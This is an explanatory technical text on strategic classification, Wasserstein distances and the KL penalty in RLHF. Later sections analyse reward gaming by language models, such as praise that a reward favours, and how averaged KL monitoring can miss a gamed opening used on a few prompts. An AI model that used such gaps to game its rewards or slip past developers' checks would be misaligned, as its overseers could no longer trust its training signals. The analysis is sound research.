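min over λ ≥ 0 of [ λBᵖ + average of max over z′ of ( loss(z′) − λ d(z, z′)ᵖ ) ],

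where d(z, z′) is the distance between the old data point z and the new one z′. The inner maximum has the same form as an applicant's best response, with the loss in place of the score and λ as the price of moving. The minimum over λ finds the price at which the budget just suffices.

We can check the formula on the ten agents by replacing the loss with the gain from acceptance. At price λ, the expression in square brackets is λ + max(0, 2 − 2λ). Its minimum is 1, at λ = 1, which matches the average gain from five acceptances out of ten, each worth 2. At that price every agent is indifferent between moving and staying, so the price alone does not determine how many pass.

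This equality holds for finite orders if the original distribution has finitely many outcomes or the data lie in a complete and separable space, such as Euclidean space. For infinite order, the formula gives every data point a cap of B. Mehrabi and colleagues cite a proof of that case for distributions with finitely many outcomes.

With a yes-or-no classifier, a best response never costs more than acceptance is worth, as *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* notes in a proof, so a price also works much like a cap. A graded score sets no such limit, because an agent has no reason to stop while her score keeps rising faster than her cost.

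### When a cap on individuals equals a budget on the distribution

Researchers in adversarial machine learning study how well classifiers hold up when an opponent alters their data. Some let the opponent move each data point a limited distance, while others let the opponent replace the whole distribution with any other within a limited Wasserstein distance. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove that the worst-case loss is the same in both cases if the Wasserstein distance is of infinite order and the two limits are equal.

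If an opponent moves every point by at most 1, the old and new distributions are within an infinite-order distance of 1, because the opponent's moves define a coupling between them. Conversely, if two distributions are within that distance, some coupling moves almost every point by at most 1, and an opponent who acts on individual points can make those moves.

The theorem requires a discrete set of labels and a loss that is measurable and never negative. The features must lie in a separable Hilbert space, such as the space of fixed-length lists of numbers with Euclidean distance. The budget applies separately to each label's cases, and the opponent cannot change labels. The loss need not be a classification error, so if we count each acceptance as a loss of 1, the theorem also covers a group that wants as many of its members accepted as possible.

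Pydi and Jog also prove that an opponent with a finite-order budget can do at least as much damage as one with a cap of the same size. The finite-order distance between two distributions is never larger than the infinite-order distance, so a finite-order budget allows every change that the cap allows, and usually more.

Pydi and Jog give an example in which limiting the average move leads to a strictly higher error than capping every move at the same size. The two labels are equally common. Cases labelled 0 are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and cases labelled 1 are all at 0. With an average budget of 3/8, an opponent can make the two groups identical by halving the position of every case labelled 0 and spreading those labelled 1 evenly between 0 and 1/2. This takes an average move of only 1/4 in each group, and any classifier will then be wrong half of the time. Under a cap of 3/8, cases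 labelled 0 that start above 3/4 can't be brought down to 3/8, and cases labelled 1 can't be pushed above it, so a classifier with its boundary at 3/8 is wrong only 3/8 of the time. Pydi and Jog print the budget as 3/4, but at that size their formula gives an error of one half under the cap too.

A bank that plans for an average budget when people face individual caps will therefore be too cautious. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, show how large the difference can be for linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, which is zero for any example that the classifier gets right by a sufficient margin. With a cap on each point, the extra term in their bound is the product of the cap, the size of the classifier's weights, and the share of examples that an attack can bring inside the margin. The usual bound for a Wasserstein budget leaves out that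 share. If an attack can bring only one example in twenty inside the margin, the extra term in the Wasserstein bound is twenty times as large. These are upper bounds on the loss, so they show how cautious each method is, and the actual losses may differ by less.

### How far a population moves when the rule changes

Distances between distributions also help to decide whether a bank that keeps retraining its model will ever settle on one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a population's response with a distribution map, which assigns to every model θ the distribution D(θ) that results from using it. The map is ε-sensitive if

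W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

for every pair of models, where W₁ is the Wasserstein distance of order 1 and ‖θ − θ′‖ is the Euclidean distance between the models' parameters. When ε is 0, the population doesn't respond at all.

Suppose a lender publishes a prediction of the average applicant's savings, and every applicant raises her savings by half the prediction. Without a prediction, the average would be 4 thousand dollars. A change of 1 in the prediction moves everyone's savings by 0.5, so ε is 0.5. If the lender first predicts 0 and then always predicts the last average it observed, its predictions will be 0, 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and so on, approaching 8, where the prediction comes true. If applicants instead raised their savings by one and a half times the prediction, the sequence would be 0, 4, 10, 19 and so on, and would never settle.

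Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that retraining converges to a single stable model whenever ε is less than γ/L. Here γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from its best value, and L measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data change. The two are equal for squared error, which the lender uses, so ε only has to be below 1. When the condition holds, each round of retraining cuts the distance from the stable model to at most εL/γ times its previous value. A stable model fits the data it produces, but another model might have a lower loss once people have responded to it.

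The proof uses the order-1 distance, W₁, through Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality. If a function changes by at most L per unit of distance, its averages under two distributions differ by at most L times the W₁ distance between them. The slope of the loss meets this condition, so a small shift in the population changes the average slope only a little, and the new best model is close to the old one.

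If nobody's response changes by more than ε per unit change in the model, the population's distribution doesn't either, because matching each person's response to one model with her response to another gives a coupling of the two distributions. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. When the bank raises its savings threshold from 5 to 5.1 thousand dollars, an applicant with 3.05 thousand gives up, and her final balance falls from 5 to 3.05 thousand. But if savings are spread evenly between 0 and 10 thousand dollars, only one applicant in a hundred gives up because of the change, and the W₁ distance between the two final distributions is just 0.039. If a tenth of all applicants had exactly 3.05 thousand, they would all give up when the threshold passed 5.05, and no finite ε would bound the change in the distribution.

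The theorem does not apply to the bank that alternated between high and low thresholds in the earlier example. That bank minimises its number of wrong decisions, and this loss does not curve upwards as the theorem requires.

Sensitivity does not depend on why the population moves. *Stochastic optimization with decision-dependent distributions* (2020) treats strategic classification as one application and requires only that the distribution map's sensitivity be small enough. Its framework can therefore include changes that nobody chose, such as a credit score that falls automatically after the bank refuses a loan. Researchers can also measure sensitivity with a chi-squared divergence, which depends on density ratios instead of distances.

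### Allowing for mistakes about how people respond

A bank can also use a Wasserstein distance to protect itself against a wrong model of its applicants. In *Zeroth-Order Methods for Convex-Concave Minmax Problems*, Maheshwari, Chiu and colleagues (2021) start with the distribution that would result if every applicant made her predicted best response. They then choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case loss over all distributions within a fixed Wasserstein distance of that one, a set called a Wasserstein ball. The size of the ball represents the bank's uncertainty about the response, not a cost to applicants.

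In the model, only people whose true label is negative change their features. Each maximises a linear score minus a convex cost, such as a multiple of the squared distance moved. In the experiments, a person's best response is to move from x to x + ζθ, where θ is the classifier's weight vector and ζ measures how easily that person can change. The hypothetical opponent can then alter anyone's features, but can change labels only for people whose true label is positive.

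These restrictions make the problem tractable. Without them, the loss after people respond might have many separate low points, and the set of possible distributions is infinite. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that under their assumptions the problem reduces to a finite one, in which the bank minimises a convex function and the opponent maximises a concave one. The theorem covers logistic regression, among other models. Their algorithm doesn't need a formula for the applicants' responses, because it can try classifiers and observe how applicants respond.

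They tested it on synthetic data with 500 and 1,000 people and ten features, five of which people could manipulate. They set ζ to 0.05 in training and then measured accuracy as the amount of manipulation grew. The standard strategic classifier, trained for exactly 0.05, lost accuracy rapidly, while the robust one declined gradually. The robust method should have this advantage when people follow the assumed formula but move further than expected. We can't determine from the synthetic test how large a ball a real lender would need.

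In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025), players protect themselves against each other in the same way. Each chooses the action with the best worst-case payoff, assuming the others' behaviour stays within a given transport distance of what she expects.

### When applicants affect one another

The transport formula for total payoff assumes that one person's change doesn't affect anyone else. This can fail in Hardt and colleagues' example of parents buying books to get a child into school, because the price of books rises if every family buys them. *Strategic Classification with Externalities* (Hossain, Micha and colleagues, 2024) adds to each agent's cost a term for the losses that other agents' changes impose on her.

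In a simple example, two families each gain 1 point per unit of books they buy. A family that buys m units pays m²/2, plus 0.5 times the product of the two families' purchases, because each drives up the price for the other. A family buying alone would buy 1 unit and have a payoff of 0.5. When both buy, each buys 2/3 of a unit and has a payoff of 0.22, and neither can do better by changing only its own purchase. If both bought half a unit instead, each would have a payoff of 0.25. They buy too much because neither takes into account what its purchases cost the other.

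Hossain and colleagues assume that any two agents impose equal losses on each other. They prove that the agents' choices then form an equilibrium if those choices maximise total score minus total moving cost minus each pair's loss, counted once. The agents' total payoff subtracts that loss twice, because both members of a pair bear it. If the sum of the moving costs and the pairs' losses is smooth and strictly convex, there is exactly one equilibrium, and the bank can compute it efficiently.

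They give two further kinds of externality. If many students falsely claim to be top of their class, a university may audit applications. Each cheat then loses more the further the others have exaggerated, while honest students lose nothing. In the second example, immigrants promise to settle in underpopulated areas to gain admission, and they drive up rents for everybody who moves there, including those who meant what they said.

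Part of the transport result still holds in the second case. Blanchet and Carlier allow an extra cost that depends only on a person's destination and on how many people end up at each destination. These extra costs add up to the same total for every plan with the same end distribution, so people's choices still form an optimal coupling. But the end distribution usually doesn't give the highest total payoff. If each person's crowding cost is proportional to the number of people at their destination, people in equilibrium behave as though they were minimising the total moving cost plus only half of the total crowding cost. A suitable tax can correct this.

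The proof doesn't extend to the university's audits, where the loss also depends on how far each person has moved. *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026) studies congestion costs that depend on both the person and the crowd. It uses optimal transport to find the assignment of people to destinations with the best total outcome when the number at each destination is fixed. People may also benefit from making the same choice as others. *Remarks on existence and uniqueness of Cournot-Nash equilibria in the non-potential case* (2014) considers games in which this benefit competes with congestion costs.

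Applicants can also get ideas from each other about what to change. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) considers people who expect similar applicants to get similar decisions. They pick someone nearby whom the bank has accepted and try to bring their own features within a certain distance of that person's, instead of aiming for a threshold. Two people with the same features may then respond differently to the same rule because they know different successful applicants.

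Suppose the threshold is 5 thousand dollars, the cost of a move is the square of its distance in thousands, and people think they need to come within 0.5 of someone the bank has accepted. Ann has 4 thousand, and the only successful applicant she knows has 5.8, so she raises her balance to 5.3 at a cost of 1.69. Beth has 4.5 and knows one with 5.6, so she raises hers to 5.1 at a cost of 0.36. The total cost is 2.05. Swapping their destinations would have produced the same final distribution at a total cost of 1.85. This could not happen with independent best responses, because Ann would have chosen 5.1, or 5, herself. She doesn't here because she knows nobody whose success would suggest that such a balance is enough.

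## The KL penalty on a whole output distribution

RLHF puts a weighted KL divergence where the applicants' total payoff has a transport cost. For each prompt, training aims for the policy π that maximises

J(π) = average of r(y) under π − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where r(y) is the proxy reward of output y and π_ref is the reference policy. The penalty weight β is a price, the amount of reward that one nat of change costs.

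Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the output with the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if r(y) measured quality perfectly, because any probability left on the second-best output would lower the average reward. The paper cites studies of translation, summarisation and code generation in which training on reward alone made the outputs less fluent and less varied.

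### Exponential tilting

The objective has an exact solution. Both of its terms are averages under π, so we can merge them:

J(π) = −β × average under π of [ ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y) − r(y)/β ].

The last two terms in the brackets are minus the logarithm of π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β). These products don't add up to one, but dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

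Writing the objective in terms of π* gives

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum, and the objective there equals β ln Z. This way of changing a distribution is called exponential tilting. It requires Z to be finite, but Z can be infinite when the rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not rare enough.

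Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior, the reward as the evidence and π* as the updated belief.

The model originally praises its user in one reply out of a hundred, so the odds of praise are 1 to 99. If praise adds 1 point to the reward of any reply, tilting multiplies those odds by e^(1/β).

| β | Replies with praise | KL divergence (nats) | Penalty (β × KL) |
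|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 0.077 | 0.038 |
| 0.2 | 60.0% | 2.09 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.56 | 0.46 |

An applicant doesn't change their features at all if the change would cost 2.1 and gain them 2. But the optimal policy under a KL penalty always shifts at least a little towards the higher reward, even when the penalty per nat is large. It never puts all its probability on the higher-reward output, even when the penalty is small.

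### What an increase in probability costs

Suppose that training raises the probability of some event, such as praise, from p to q. The cheapest way to do this is to scale all outputs with praise by the same factor, q/p, and all the others by (1 − q)/(1 − p). The price in nats is then

q ln( q/p ) + (1 − q) ln( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ).

Any other way of reaching q gives a larger KL divergence, because it also changes the proportions among the outputs with praise or among those without it. Raising praise from 1 to 50 per cent of replies requires a divergence of at least 1.61 nats. Making praise certain requires at least ln(1/p), which is 4.61 nats if it starts at 1 per cent.

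Removing an event with probability p and rescaling the rest of the distribution incurs a KL penalty of ln(1/(1 − p)), which is tiny if the event was rare. Korbak and colleagues mention a dialogue system that must never curse but can otherwise behave as before. If 2 per cent of its replies contained a curse, removing them would incur a penalty of about 0.02 nats.

The KL divergence rises faster as the event becomes more likely. If the reference probability is 1 per cent, going from 1 to 2 per cent adds 0.004 nats, while going from 50 to 51 per cent adds 0.046. In general, the divergence increases with the event's probability at a rate equal to the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the reference odds. This rate starts at zero and grows without limit as the event approaches certainty. The optimal policy raises the probability until β times this rate equals the extra reward.

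The KL penalty is infinite for a policy that ever produces an output to which the reference policy gives zero probability. Tilting never produces such an output, because zero multiplied by e^(r/β) is still zero, however high the reward. Language models rarely give a text a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the penalty is finite but can be very high. For example, if the reference policy gives each token in a 50-token string a probability of 0.001, a policy that always produces that string has a KL divergence of 345 nats from the reference.

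As in the bank example, the KL penalty does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. Suppose a model answers a greeting with "Hello" 98 per cent of the time, "Hello!" 1 per cent of the time and "Go away" 1 per cent of the time. Raising either "Hello!" or "Go away" to 50 per cent gives a penalty of 1.61 nats, although the change to "Hello!" would hardly matter to a user. A transport cost based on text similarity would be far lower for that change than for the change to "Go away".

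The effect of changing one output's probability on the KL divergence also depends on the probabilities of the other outputs. Suppose the reference probabilities of "Hello", "Hi" and "Hey" are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the current ones are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Training then raises "Hey" by one percentage point. If that point comes from "Hello", which is already below its reference probability, the divergence rises by about 0.007 nats. If it comes from "Hi", which is above its reference probability, the divergence falls by about as much.

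### Adding up over tokens and prompts

By the chain rule, the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over whole replies is a sum with one term for each token position. Each term is the KL divergence between the policies' next-token distributions given the text so far, averaged over the texts that the trained policy writes.

Suppose that training makes a reply always begin with a token that had a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy, and that everything after it follows the reference policy. The KL divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, at the first position and zero at every later one, so the total is 6.9 nats regardless of the reply's length. Raising the probability of ten tokens from 0.5 to 1 each gives about the same total, because 0.5^10 is also about 0.001.

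A rare opening that leads into a long passage of flattery can therefore add little to the KL divergence, provided the reference policy would have continued the same way after that opening. A slight change to every token can add much more. At the third of a nat per token in Ziegler and colleagues' experiment, a reply of 1,000 tokens would add 333 nats. If a developer watches the average per token instead of the total, the 6.9-nat opening is hard to notice, since it adds only 0.007 nats per token to a reply of that length.

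Averaging over prompts can also hide a change. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, note that the theory treats each prompt separately, while training in practice optimises an average over many prompts. If the policy uses the 6.9-nat opening on only 1 per cent of prompts and matches the reference on the rest, the average divergence is 0.069 nats. According to Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, researchers monitor the KL divergence during training because a very large value can be a sign of a bug or a broken model. An average of 0.069 nats would not raise that suspicion, even if every reply in the affected 1 per cent were gamed.

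With a fixed β, this averaging doesn't make gaming more attractive, because it also divides the reward gained on those prompts by a hundred. The opening is still worth having only if it adds more than about 6.9β to a reply's reward. But a target for the average divergence works like the loan broker's average budget, which lets him spend on a few clients what he saves on the others. If the policy stayed at the reference on 99 per cent of prompts, a target of 8 nats per reply would allow 800 nats on the other 1 per cent. That is enough to raise more than a hundred tokens in each affected reply from a reference probability of 0.001 to certainty.

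### Nats and the best of many tries

A simpler way to raise the reward is to draw n outputs from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest score. This is called best-of-n selection. It doesn't change the model's parameters, but it does produce a new output distribution, so it also has a KL divergence from the reference. Researchers long used the formula

ln n − (n − 1)/n

for this divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The bound is nearly exact if n is small enough that the same output is unlikely to come up twice, which is usual for long texts.

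| Outputs drawn | Upper bound on the divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 |
| 100 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 8,100 | 8.00 |

A divergence of 8 nats is thus about as much selection as choosing the best of 8,100 replies. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning using a slightly different match, which pairs a budget of Δ nats with e^Δ draws, or about 3,000 draws for 8 nats.

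The bound can be far too high when there are few possible outputs. Beirami and colleagues give an example with two equally likely outputs, with rewards of 1 and 0. With four draws, the better output is selected unless all four draws give the worse one, so its probability rises to 15/16. The divergence is 0.46 nats, compared with the bound's 0.64. With a thousand draws, the better output is practically certain, but the divergence is still only 0.69 nats, while the bound gives 5.91. By the event-price formula, making an event of probability 1/2 certain takes a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and more draws can't raise the divergence above that.

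We can also ask how much reward a nat buys. Suppose that the rewards of the reference policy's outputs follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Tilting slides the whole curve up by σ²/β, at a price of σ²/(2β²) nats, so

gain in average reward = σ √(2 × KL).

Raising the mean reward by two standard deviations takes 2 nats of KL divergence, and raising it by four takes 8. For the same reward distribution, the best of 1,000 draws averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, while tilting with the same 5.91 nats would reach 3.44. Best-of-n therefore comes close to the highest average reward possible for that KL divergence in this case, which fits the strong results that Beirami and colleagues report from earlier experiments.

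Reinforcement learning often needs more KL divergence to reach the same reward. Lambert writes that methods which change the model's parameters use much more KL than best-of-n. Korbak and colleagues mention an experiment by Bai and others in which reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence throughout training, and say that their Bayesian view doesn't yet explain this. The bell-curve formula would explain it, but only if the policy at each stage of training earned close to the highest reward possible at its KL divergence.

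### Is the penalty a manipulation cost?

In strategic classification, one player publishes a scorer and another responds, incurring a manipulation cost. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this setup directly to language models. The leader is whoever supplies the reward model, and the follower is the language model, which responds with the tilted distribution π*.

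The reward model isn't published the way a bank might publish its rule, but the training algorithm doesn't need the formula because it can submit outputs and get their scores back. It is like an applicant who can apply thousands of times and learn from the decisions. The algorithm learns nothing about outputs it never submits, so a high reward on a text that the policy has almost no chance of producing may have no effect on training.

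The tilted distribution π* is mathematically an exact best response, since no other policy has a higher reward after the penalty. But an algorithm sets the policy's parameters rather than the policy choosing them, and it may stop at a different distribution. Korbak and colleagues point out that there may be no setting of the parameters that produces π* exactly. They distinguish failures where the reward defines the wrong target distribution from failures where the algorithm doesn't come close enough to the right one.

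*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that the penalty often makes little difference in practice. Gao and colleagues found that training with a KL penalty produced more proxy reward, but no more true reward, than training without one and stopping at the same KL divergence. Lambert is more favourable, writing that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence but may require more training steps. If Gao and colleagues are right, the stopping point matters more than the penalty, and the follower is better described as an agent who runs out of time than as one who weighs the penalty against the gain in reward. Even without an explicit penalty, the policy is not entirely free to move, because the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, has its own term that limits how far the policy changes in each step.

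The analogy is weakest in treating the KL penalty as a real cost. An applicant who borrows from a cousin owes a real favour, and the bank can't decide how large it is. The developer of a language model knows the KL penalty exactly and sets its weight, β. The penalty uses up no money or effort, and it disappears after training, when the model can produce a gamed reply as easily as any other. In this respect it resembles a tax more than a cost. Raising β could make almost any gaming unprofitable, but it would also prevent improvements, because a better answer and flattery with the same density ratio receive the same penalty.

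A cost on a whole distribution can also be real. *Moral Hazard and the Optimality of Debt* (Hebert, 2018) studies borrowers who may take excessive risks or put in too little effort once they have an investor's money. They can choose the distribution of their project's returns, at a cost measured by a divergence. In the benchmark model, financing with debt minimises the resulting losses. The investor can design the contract but can't set the borrower's cost, so this case is closer to the bank's problem than RLHF is.

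Wang and colleagues draw a similar parallel with contracts, in which the reward model corresponds to a schedule of payments and the reply to the outcome that determines the payment. In a standard contract model, the agent chooses an action, which leads to each outcome with some fixed probability. In their version, the language model chooses the probabilities of the outcomes directly. They also note that other researchers, modeling training in which the policy and the reward model take turns to change, have made the policy the leader and the reward model the follower. Who leads is therefore partly a modeling choice, but when the reward model stays fixed during training, it is natural to treat its supplier as the leader.

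### Designing a reward for a tilted response

If a developer knows how a policy will respond to a reward, the reward that leads to the best result may not be the one that describes the user's preferences. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a political question to which a model gives a left-leaning answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral answer 10 per cent. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral answer at 2, and β is 1.

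With these values as rewards, tilting raises the probability of the neutral answer from 10 to 23 per cent, and the user's average value is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3 instead, the probability reaches 69 per cent and the average value is 1.69. The second pair of rewards overcomes the model's original tendency by exaggerating the user's preference.

The improvement raises the KL divergence from 0.07 to 1.00 nats. With only two outputs, the tilt depends on the reward difference divided by β, so tripling the difference has the same effect as cutting β to a third. In this example, β was therefore too high for this user, and a developer could have lowered it instead of changing the reward.

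With more than two outputs, the shape of the reward also matters. Wang and colleagues consider rewards between 0 and B, and prove that the user's average value is highest when the reward is B for every output the user values above a threshold and 0 for every output below it. The threshold equals the average value the user receives after the policy has responded to the reward.

The proof depends on the effect of slightly raising the reward for a single output, which makes that output more likely and all the others less likely in proportion to their current probabilities. The user gains if the output is better than the current average and loses if it is worse. The user therefore keeps gaining by raising the reward of every above-average output until it reaches B, and by lowering the reward of every below-average output until it reaches 0.

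Suppose a model can give three answers, with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the user values these answers at 0, 1 and 2, respectively. Let β be 1 and B be 2.

| Reward for the three answers | User's average value after the response |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 (no change) | 0.35 |
| 0, 0, 2 (best answer only) | 0.75 |
| 0, 1, 2 (the user's own values) | 0.81 |
| 0, 2, 2 (threshold) | 0.89 |

The threshold is 0.89, so the second answer, worth 1, is above it. Rewarding only the best answer achieves less because that answer starts with a probability of 0.05, and multiplying this by e² doesn't raise it far. A policy that avoids the worst answer will mostly have to use the second. The threshold reward treats the two good answers the same, so the second remains five times as common as the third.

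A bank raises its threshold because undeserving applicants will move up to it. In Wang and colleagues' theorem, the rewards are based on what the user really values, so the proxy matches the quality it is meant to measure. The supplier instead has to correct for a policy that moves too little. Gaming is relevant only to the limit B on rewards, which Wang and colleagues justify with earlier findings that bounded rewards reduce gaming.

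The bound on rewards also limits the KL divergence. If a reward between 0 and B tilts the distribution of whole replies, no density ratio can exceed e^(B/β), so the divergence is at most B/β. The methods in the experiments work token by token, and each token can have a bonus of up to B, so the bound in the proof is B/β times the number of tokens. A small B therefore matters more for long replies.

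Wang and colleagues tested the idea on methods that steer a model while it writes, without retraining it. One, ARGS, takes the ten most likely next tokens, uses a reward model to score the text with each of them added, and combines this score with the token's original probability. The other, controlled decoding, uses a second model trained to predict the final reward of an unfinished reply. Wang and colleagues also replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, because with a sharp threshold, a small error in the score could change the reward from 0 to B.

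The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, and the prompts came from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and SHP. The table gives the reward model's average score for the replies.

| Model, method and prompts | No steering | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, ARGS, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.33 |
| Qwen, ARGS, SHP | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.40 |
| Qwen, controlled decoding, HH-RLHF | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.23 |
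| Qwen, controlled decoding, SHP | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.37 |
| Llama, ARGS, HH-RLHF | −0.24 | 1.87 | 2.04 |
| Llama, ARGS, SHP | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.29 |

Shaping raised the score in all six cases, with little change in the variety of the replies or their relevance to the prompt. Wang and colleagues left out controlled decoding for Llama because it didn't improve on the unsteered model even with the original reward. They had tuned β for the original reward, choosing the best value before the replies began to deteriorate, so weakening the KL penalty alone would probably not have produced the same gains.

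The position of the threshold also seems to matter. For Qwen on the SHP prompts with ARGS, simply capping the reward gave a score of 3.29, a threshold at the unsteered model's average score gave 3.30, and the theorem's threshold gave 3.40. With controlled decoding, the scores were 2.96, 3.18 and 3.37, respectively.

When the reward model that guided the replies also scores them, a higher score could be a result of gaming. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 compare pairs of replies. On average, it rated the replies from the shaped reward as equal to or better than those from the original method in 67 per cent of comparisons. Because this figure counts ties as successes, two equally good methods could score above 50 per cent. In another check, one reward model guided the replies and a different one scored them. Shaping still raised the score in all three combinations, but in one only from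 −4.58 to −4.52. The two reward models in that combination disagreed on about 40 per cent of pairs of replies.

Wang and colleagues also tested a weaker KL penalty more directly, by running ARGS on Qwen with the original reward and raising 1/β from 0.5 to 2. The reward model's scores rose, but the share of replies that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unsteered model's fell below 40 per cent. When they capped the reward for each token at 2, the scores were lower and this decline did not occur.

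These experiments don't exactly test the theorem, which assumes that the follower draws replies at random from the tilted distribution. In the experiments, the model always took the token with the highest combined score. Wang and colleagues leave training with shaped rewards to future work, so it is still unknown whether a policy that learns from such a reward would respond as the formula predicts.

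## Which gaming strategies each cost makes cheap

A KL penalty is low for strategies that produce more of what the reference distribution already contains in reasonable amounts, while a moving cost is low for strategies that produce something close to what is already there, however rare the result is. The calculations in this section apply both measures to the same changes to show how much this difference matters. They use invented numbers and don't describe any real model or population.

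### A near-copy and a very different answer

Suppose a model can give one of three answers to a prompt, and an edit changes a single word. The ordinary answer has a reference probability of 0.949999. A very different answer, 50 edits away from either of the others, has a reference probability of 0.05. A near-copy of the ordinary answer, one edit away from it, has a reference probability of 0.000001.

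| Change in the model's replies | KL divergence (nats) | Transport cost (edits per reply) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the different answer | 3.0 | 47.5 |
| Always the near-copy | 13.8 | 3.45 |
| The different answer half the time | 0.83 | 22.5 |
| The near-copy half the time | 6.21 | 0.50 |

Making the different answer certain multiplies its probability by 20, which takes ln 20 = 3.0 nats. It also takes 50 edits to each of 95 per cent of replies, an average of 47.5 edits per reply. Making the near-copy certain multiplies its probability by a million, which takes 13.8 nats. But 95 per cent of replies need only one edit and the other 5 per cent need 50, so the average is 0.95 + 2.5 = 3.45 edits. The near-copy therefore takes more than four times as many nats as the different answer, but less than a tenth as many edits.

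The figures for making half of the replies near-copies are the lowest possible under each cost, but they come from different changes to the replies. KL divergence is lowest when probability is taken from the other two answers in proportion to their shares, so the different answer falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent. Turning each of those different answers into a near-copy takes 50 edits, which brings the average to 1.73 edits per reply. Transport cost is lowest when only ordinary answers are edited and the different answer stays at 5 per cent. The KL divergence is then 6.22 nats instead of 6.21.

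Suppose a flawed reward model gives both of the unusual answers 5 points more than the ordinary one. With β at 1, exponential tilting raises the different answer to 88.6 per cent of replies and the near-copy to only 0.002 per cent. If each edit costs 1 point instead, turning an ordinary answer into the near-copy gains 5 points at a cost of 1. The near-copy then makes up 95 per cent of replies, and the different answer stays at 5 per cent. A developer who reads a hundred samples from the reference policy before training would almost certainly see the different answer and almost certainly miss the near-copy.

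*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with single words. A model has to name what is in a picture of a small cat. The reference policy favours "cat", one trained policy favours "kitten" and another favours "table". The KL divergence is infinite for both trained policies because the reference policy gives their words zero probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite because it compares each distribution with the average of the two, is the same for both. A Wasserstein distance based on meaning puts "kitten" closer to the reference than "table".

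The two costs can also rank distributions in opposite orders on real data. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, compared a low-contrast version of an image with the original and with a version too dark to show much detail. They described each image by the share of its pixels at each of 256 grey levels. The KL divergence from the low-contrast image was 5.05 for the original and 2.33 for the dark version, while the order-1 Wasserstein distance was 30.7 for the original and 84.0 for the dark version. Anyone planning for every distribution within some KL divergence of the low-contrast image therefore can't include the original without also including the dark version.

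The transport ranking depends on the choice of distance, though. Inserting the word "not" is a single edit, but it can reverse an answer's meaning. This change has a low cost under a distance that counts edits, but may not under one that compares meanings. In the extreme case, every change counts as a distance of 1. The transport cost then equals the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event (Gozlan and Léonard, 2010, *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*). Always giving the different answer would then cost 0.95 and always giving the near-copy would cost 0.999999, so the near-copy would lose its advantage.

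### Bunching and rescaling

Suppose a population's scores follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Everyone who scores at least 1 wins a prize worth 1. Without gaming, 15.9 per cent of the population wins.

If a change costs the square of its distance, it is worth making when the distance is less than 1. Everyone who starts between 0 and 1 therefore moves to exactly 1, and half of the population passes. A KL penalty can produce the same pass rate. Tilting multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β), so raising them from 0.189 to 1 requires a β of about 0.60. This multiplies the density by about 3.15 at every score above 1 and by about 0.59 at every score below 1.

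| Score | Before gaming | After moving | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 29.7% |
| Between 0 and 1 | 34.1% | 0% | 20.3% |
| Exactly 1 | 0% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Between 1 and 2 | 13.6% | 13.6% | 42.8% |
| Above 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 7.2% |

Moving agents' features leaves a spike in the density at the threshold and an empty stretch below it. Reweighting the distribution creates no spike or gap, but the density still jumps from 0.14 to 0.76 at the threshold. A jump in a histogram is therefore weaker evidence of moving than a spike next to a gap.

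The high scores differ too. Under the moving cost, nobody has a reason to go past 1, so the average score among winners falls from 1.53 to 1.17. Scores above 1 all earn the same reward, so reweighting keeps them in their original proportions. The average among winners stays at 1.53, and scores above 2 become three times as common.

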